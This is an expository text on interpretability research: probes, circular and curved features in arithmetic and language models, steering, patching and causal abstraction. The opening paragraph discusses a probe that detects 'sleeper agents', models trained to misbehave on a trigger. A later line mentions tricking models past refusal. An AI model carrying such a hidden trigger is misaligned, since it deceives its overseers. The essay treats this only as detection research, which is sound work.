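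For some purposes, a property only needs to be readable. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe for "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. The probe distinguished between inputs with and without the trigger with a score above 0.99. Someone who only wants a warning does not need to know whether the model uses the probe's direction, but the probe still has to work on the data they will encounter. When von Klinski and colleagues tested a similarly built probe on their characters with false beliefs, it scored 0.549.

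## Circular features in networks that add and count

For a few arithmetic tasks, researchers have worked out both the shape of a feature and the calculation that uses it. These are the strongest cases for realism about features, because we can use the rules of arithmetic to work out what each step of a proposed calculation should produce. Many of these features are circles or curves, which no single direction can describe.

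### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised these pairs, but after much longer training it also got nearly all the others right.

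Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number on several circles. On a circle of frequency k, each number is k/113 of a full turn past the previous one. For k = 14, this is about 44.6°. Leaving out full turns, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same position as 38.2°. This is the position of 17, so adding the angles and leaving out full turns has the same effect as adding the numbers and subtracting 113.

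The network stores each position as the cosine and sine of its angle, so it needs a trigonometric identity to add two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For 50 and 80 this gives

0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786

which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

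The score is 1 for the correct answer, 17, and lower for all the others. But 25 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps of 44.6° from 17, which is almost a full turn. The network separates such close scores by using five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 17 would have a total score of 5 and 25 about 1.4.

The frequencies are visible in the weights. The input weights could have contained any mixture of 56 frequencies, but only six were more than negligible, and later parts of the network used five of them. The output weights consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The identity requires its two products to have weights of equal size and opposite sign, and for frequency 14 the measured weights were 44.6 and −43.6.

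Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the outputs and measured the loss, which is lower when the network's predictions are better. Removing any of the five raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

This is what the strong feature hypothesis leads us to expect, since the network works at least as well when only the proposed features remain. The researchers also did not choose the number five, whereas they do choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary. But this tiny network does only one thing, and larger networks may not be so tidy.

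### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some use a different procedure. The paper calls the addition of angles the "clock" and the other procedure the "pizza". In the pizza, the network averages the two numbers' positions on the circle, which gives a point inside it.

A clock face shows how this works. The pairs 1 and 5, and 2 and 4, both add up to 6, and their midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 9, on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 12 and 6 add up to 6, and 1 and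 7 add up to 8, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

The pizza's score for an answer is therefore the clock's score multiplied by

|cos(half the angle between a and b)|

which is zero when the numbers are opposite. In a network whose attention was fixed, so that it always drew equally on both numbers, the scores varied with the distance between the numbers as this formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula 75 per cent. With one circle the network got 33 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91 per cent, because each circle covers pairs that the others get wrong. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a clock.

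Many networks used neither procedure. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in clear circles, and some of the others used lines or more complicated curves. This counts against the idea that every network trained on a task learns the same features, but not against realism about the features of a particular network, since the researchers could find out which procedure a network used.

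Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the pizza's disc of midpoints in both kinds. They then trained 703 networks of each design and found almost no difference between networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

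*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes a strategy that all these networks share. On the frequency-14 circle modulo 113, the nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. When a neuron that responds to this group is active, the answer is probably one of the group's members. Neurons with other frequencies respond to different groups, and the correct answer is the number that the groups have in common. The Chinese remainder theorem works in a similar way. A number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

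The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus should only about double the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in networks with a wide range of moduli, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. This is good support for the shared strategy, because the counts could easily have grown faster.

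Whether the networks use the same algorithm still depends on how much detail we ignore. In another design, which receives the two numbers separately, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. They count this as the same kind of object because flattening the doughnut gives the disc. But flattening loses information, which is why the pizza algorithm fails for opposite numbers.

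The circles and the final scores have survived this dispute, but the account of how a network gets from two angles to their sum has changed. Removing frequencies had shown which circles the network needed but not how it combined them. Similarly, Perrin's count of molecules outlasted his picture of them as hard, elastic balls. The circles also recur in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

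### Days and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A circle qualifies under their definition, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position and most points need both coordinates. Latitude and longitude do not form a single two-dimensional feature if they vary independently, and neither do breeds of dog if only one is present at a time.

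Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and the larger model Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order, and those from another group did the same for the months.

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the point for Monday to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, so a model can evidently have a circle of days without being able to calculate with it.

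*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, one of the larger models, answers month questions by adding numbers rather than by moving round the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. It never answered with a month. The copied activations also produced different numbers depending on whether March had come from a sum of 3 or of 15. Moving round a circle of twelve months would have lost this difference.

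The model uses circles for the addition, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12. On the circle of period 10, for instance, 4 and 14 share a position, so a number's position gives its last digit. Feucht and colleagues found that the same 28 neurons in one layer compute these sums for months, days, hours and plain numbers.

Both findings can be true. Engels and colleagues changed the day in the question, and their result shows that the model reads the day from the circle, but not that it adds by rotating. The circle can be a real and useful feature even if rotation, the most obvious explanation for its shape, is wrong.

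The circle of days may not be a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation slightly towards the previous or next day, as if positions between the days represented the time of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that these shifts were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° or more between neighbouring days, and that phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. When they moved an activation halfway to the next day, the model's prediction of a train's hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

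Gupta and colleagues also moved activations steadily round the ring in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They therefore regard the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Anyone can draw a smooth curve through seven points, but the model may not use the parts of the curve between them.

### Counting characters along a curve

A better candidate for a curved feature comes from a quantity with many more values. When a document's lines have a fixed maximum length, a language model predicting the text must predict where each line ends. It receives the text in chunks, without an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

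In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. If the next word is "tin", the line would have 46 characters with the space, so the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would have 51, so the model should start a new line. To choose correctly, the model needs the current count, the limit and the length of the word it predicts.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve that needed about six dimensions. A linear probe could predict the count very accurately, even though the model didn't store it along a single direction. They argue that the curve is an efficient compromise, because a single direction would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart and a separate direction for each count would take up 150 dimensions.

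The model calculates with the curve. It has a similar curve for the line limit, and some attention heads rotate one curve so it matches the other when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain. The model then represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from those that do not.

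Gurnee and colleagues tested this by deleting the six dimensions from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where a line should end but changed little elsewhere. In the example with 42 characters, they also replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Doing this in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line. They also found sequences of ordinary characters that disrupt the count.

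### One object in many pieces

A dictionary of separate directions can describe a curve only in pieces. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten dictionary features cover the character count. One responds between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between about 45 and 65, and so on. Usually two or three are active at once, and together they rebuild the curve well. But a researcher who saw only a list of features would find ten items with many connections between them instead of one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

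A dictionary may have no natural size. Suppose, for example, that activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and an autoencoder with evenly spaced directions may use only one at a time. The largest squared error is 0.50 with 4 directions, 0.15 with 8, and 0.04 with 16. The error keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so larger dictionaries would keep splitting the circle into smaller arcs. Real dictionaries may be less arbitrary, since Gurnee and colleagues found similar character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, although some features split further according to the line limit.

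Curved features also remove part of the problem of choosing directions. Rotating the two axes of a circle's plane changes the cosine and sine for the number 50, just as a different choice of axes changes the coordinates of the activation (4, 2). But the angle between 50 and 80 stays the same, and the network's addition depends on angles. A realist can therefore accept the circle as real without believing that any particular pair of axes belongs to the network.

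These results count against the strong feature hypothesis, which requires each direction to have a meaning of its own. We cannot identify the network's input number from a cosine of 0.341 alone. But the results need not count against features in general. Physicists still believed in atoms after splitting them, because the chemists' formulas and the count of molecules remained correct. Similarly, Engels and colleagues found the circles by using the older method, which looks for separate directions. The plane they found with an autoencoder worked nearly as well in their interventions as one fitted directly to the days, and much better when applied to a different layer.

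These cases look more like a correction than a refutation, but the correction makes "feature" a looser term. If any shape can be a feature, features become too easy to find, as the ring of days suggests. A claim about a curve needs evidence that the model uses the positions along it. Gurnee and colleagues have this evidence for character counts, and knowing which quantity to look for helped them. Engels and colleagues searched without such a guess and found few circles they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare or they had failed to recognise the others.

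## Changing features and watching the output

Rutherford and the physicists at SLAC learned what was inside a target by firing particles at it and recording what came out. Interpretability researchers similarly change a network's activations and record how the output changes. Such experiments can provide evidence that a network uses a feature, which a probe alone cannot do. But researchers can also change the output by forcing the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

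### Steering, ablation and patching

In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, the next layer subtracts the second value from the first. The activation (4, 2) equals 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), and the output is 2.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a chosen direction to an activation. If the activation is (4, 2), adding 3 × (1, −1) gives (7, −1) and raises the output from 2 to 8, while adding 3 × (1, 1) gives (7, 5) and leaves the output at 2. In many networks a neuron's value cannot fall below zero, so (7, −1) might be an activation that no input could produce.

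In ablation, researchers remove a component, for example by setting it to zero. Zero can be an extreme value for a component that is always large in normal use, so they often replace the component with its average over many inputs instead.

In patching, researchers replace one component of an activation with the corresponding component from a different input. Suppose a second input has the activation (9, 3), which equals 6 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1), and an output of 6. If researchers run the first input but take the (1, −1) component from the second, the activation becomes 3 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (6, 0) and the output becomes 6, the same as for the second input. If they take the (1, 1) component instead, the activation becomes (7, 5) and the output stays at 2. Patching usually disturbs the network less than steering does because the network itself produced both components, although it may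 never have combined them.

### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had amplified a single feature, one normally active when the model processed a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the altered model recommended spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge in fog.

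Anthropic regarded the result as a sign that it was beginning to understand how language models work. The result suggests that the feature's label was roughly right, since pushing the feature harder made the model talk more about the bridge. But it is weak evidence about what the feature does at its normal strength. It also doesn't single out one direction, because several directions can have similar effects.

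### From Texas to California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps between a question and its answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a "replacement model", in which 30 million sparse features replace most of Haiku's neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced each other and the answer. The replacement is inexact, so a graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku. They tested these hypotheses by changing features in Haiku itself.

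Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

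The California features may simply make Californian words more likely, and "Sacramento" is the obvious one in a sentence about capitals. Two other experiments are harder to explain this way. In one, the researchers prompted Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, but replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms. Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time. The synonym features came from an English prompt, so they could not simply have carried the French or Chinese word.

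In the other experiment, the researchers studied the sum 36 + 59 and found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active when Haiku predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The final 8 is correct for the new sum, and the intervention could easily have produced a different digit.

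Most of these results are single cases, but Lindsey and colleagues give a success rate for rhyming poems. They had found features for a rhyming word that were active before Haiku began the line ending in that word. When they inserted such features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, Haiku ended the line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and they got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

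The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring what the interventions did, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. But their procedure holds activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some agreement between the graph and the effects on other features. They therefore treat changes in Haiku's final answer as the most important evidence. Some interventions also required setting features to unnaturally high strengths. The synonym features worked only at about four times their original strength, and the researchers used six times.

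### Hacking's criterion applied to features

Hacking argues that we should believe in things we can use to manipulate other things. The addition feature seems to pass this test, since Lindsey and colleagues found it in a simple sum and then used it to change a date in the model's output.

However, the test is much easier to pass in a network than in a laboratory. A physicist can only spray a target with particles that exist, but an engineer can add any list of numbers to an activation, and nearly any list will change the output if the numbers are large enough. To be evidence that a feature is real, an intervention should have a specific effect that researchers can predict from what the feature normally does. The changes to "Sacramento" and 1998 meet this stricter condition.

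Even a specific effect that researchers predicted can mislead them. Suppose a network labels film reviews, and most of it contributes 1 to the output for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. It also has two spare neurons. The first is 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every review, but later layers would add its value to the output if it changed. For a positive review, the spare neurons are (2, 0) and the output is 1. For a negative review, they are (−2, 0) and the output is −1.

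A researcher now runs the positive review and patches in the (1, 1) component from the negative one:

(2, 0) = 1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

(−2, 0) = −1 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, −1)

patched: −1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (0, −2)

The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, the same as for a negative review. A probe along (1, 1) also separates the two kinds of review perfectly, but the network never uses this direction to label reviews. The patch works by activating a normally inactive path through the second neuron.

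Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount a dispute over this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Critics showed that patching along learned directions could activate dormant paths and so misrepresent how a network works. Supporters replied that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and control the output. That is a good defence if the goal is control, but it does not help a realist, who wants to know what the network does when nobody intervenes.

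Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction, because other parts of the network may make up for the one that researchers remove.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* suggests limiting conclusions to what researchers have tested. If changing an activation makes a model refuse more requests, researchers can conclude that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not yet that they have found the model's refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new attempts to trick the model.

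### Comparisons with simple methods

If autoencoder latents are a network's own features, we might expect them to be good for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared them with other methods in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

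score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
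| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for producing it. Using labelled examples to choose latents raised their detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. With every method, stronger steering made the answers follow the user's instruction less well.

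The autoencoders' poor results were partly due to bad labels. The concepts came from published descriptions of latents. A language model had written these descriptions, and they often missed abstract meanings. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They also chose a separate strength for each latent. On several of the websites, latents then steered about as well as LoRA had for Wu and colleagues, though usually still not as well as prompts.

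In Jørgensen and Hansen's study, leaving out the filter that selected latents by their effect on the model's output made only a modest difference, and this matters more for realism than the scores do. Latents that were active on posts about a topic usually also pushed the model towards that topic, even when nobody had selected them for that effect. This agreement between reading and steering could have failed, as it did for the probes in *AxBench*. However, it applies only to the best-matched latents, and Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

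Prompts also work by changing activations, and they do so through states that the network learned to handle in training, so their success is not evidence against features. But if a sentence of instructions can make a model talk about a bridge more reliably than changing a latent can, then getting the model to talk about the bridge by changing the latent is weak evidence that the latent corresponds to a real feature.

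### Features for reasoning

An intervention can also show that a feature has the wrong label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026) examined latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. The study changed the text rather than the activations, which keeps the network in states it can reach on its own.

Researchers tested supposed reasoning latents by inserting a few words or word fragments associated with each one into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets. For the rest, a language model searched for counterexamples and produced texts without reasoning that activated the latents, as well as paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but suppressed them. In a small steering test, changing the latents hardly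 affected the models' benchmark scores.

These results count against the label "reasoning", but they don't count against the latents being real features. A latent for words such as "therefore" could be a real feature that is common in reasoning. Physicists made a similar correction when they dropped the idea that a proton contains only three quarks but still accepted the quarks they had found by scattering.

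### Causal abstraction

Researchers often want to test a whole procedure rather than one feature. Causal abstraction formally tests whether a network carries out a proposed procedure, including its intermediate steps. Researchers make the same swap in the procedure and the network, and check whether the answers still agree.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four items. The correct output is "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. The proposed procedure compares the items in each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. For A, A, B, C, only the first pair matches, so the output is "no". For D, E, F, F, the first pair does not match. If we run the procedure on A, A, B, C but replace the first pair's result with the one from D, E, F, F, neither pair counts as matching and the output is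 "yes". The network passes if the corresponding swap in its activations also changes its output to "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps the network passes.

To make the swap, researchers have to decide which part of the activation holds the result for the first pair. They use a reversible map to rewrite the activation as a new list of numbers, swap some of these, and convert the list back. A linear map rewrites the activation in terms of new directions, as we rewrote (4, 2) in terms of diagonals. A nonlinear map can be far more complicated.

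Sutter and colleagues proved that the test is nearly useless if any reversible map is allowed. Their theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that changing any one layer could produce any answer. It also assumes that the network has room for the procedure's steps and that the possible inputs could in principle be listed. Under these conditions, any procedure that solves the task passes the test perfectly.

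The reason is roughly that each input leaves a different activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, compute what the procedure would answer after the swap, and produce an activation that the rest of the network will turn into that answer. The map, rather than the network, then does the calculation. A nonlinear probe can mislead in a similar way by learning the task itself.

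The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it or that it would work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used small Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With nonlinear maps, accuracy on new examples reached 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

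Linear maps were much less likely to produce false matches. For the largest of these models, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only once training was complete. Restricting causal abstraction to linear maps therefore makes it a real test again.

The restriction needs a justification because the choice of map can change the conclusion. In the task with four items, Sutter and colleagues found the results of the comparisons in all three layers when they used nonlinear maps. With linear maps, they found them in the first two layers but much less clearly in the third. They see no principled way to choose between maps without knowing how networks store information.

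A partial answer is that layers can most easily use information that lies along directions, as in the Othello network. Linear maps can also handle circular features, because they can pick out the plane containing a circle and swap that whole plane. But they would miss any result that a network stores in a truly nonlinear form.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even strict tests can leave several explanations standing. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, including

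(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. If both inputs are 1, the two brackets contain 1 and 1 in the upper formula, but 0 and 0 in the lower one.

The researchers first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85. On average, they could assign logical operations such as AND and OR to a circuit's neurons in about 536 ways, which gives some 45,500 explanations. They then started from two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network where swaps had exactly the effects that one of the procedures would produce. They found 159 such places, including some for each procedure.

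The 45,500 explanations are less contradictory than they seem. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who draws a line between 0 and 1 will call it an OR neuron, and one who draws it between 1 and 2 will call it an AND neuron. Both labels are coarse descriptions of the same sum, so a realist can accept both. This argument is weaker against the 159 results from swaps, because those explanations also had to predict what happened when researchers changed the activations.

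It is unclear how far the problem extends to large models. The number of explanations rose quickly with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, though only up to four functions. A language model does many things at once, which may rule out explanations that would fit any one of them. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers.

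They leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions, and few physicists worry about which is correct. But a realist about one particular procedure cannot be indifferent in this way, and has to settle for realism about what the surviving procedures have in common.

### Stricter tests and the comparison with electrons

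Researchers can make these tests harder to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the trained network with networks that have only some layers randomised and with partly trained versions of itself, in addition to the usual comparison with a network whose weights are all random.

It also helps to predict the result in detail before making the change, as researchers did when they flipped discs in the Othello network. Most predictions about language models are less exact. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, predicted what Haiku would answer after a swap, but not how strong the swap had to be. A better account of the synonym features would have explained why those features had to be four times stronger than normal.

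The physicists at SLAC already understood electrons well enough to separate the electrons' effects from the proton's. A researcher who trains a map to find a feature does not know beforehand how much of the result will come from the map. With Sutter and colleagues' random networks, essentially all of the result came from the map.

An experiment can force a system into an abnormal state and still provide evidence about what the system normally contains. The electrons at SLAC broke protons apart, but physicists could work out what had been inside because they had a theory of these collisions. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model responds when a feature is pushed far outside its normal range.

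Interpretability researchers have one advantage over the physicists, because they can compare every activation after an intervention with the values that ordinary inputs produce. In the film-review example, this comparison would show that the second neuron was at −2, a value no review had produced.
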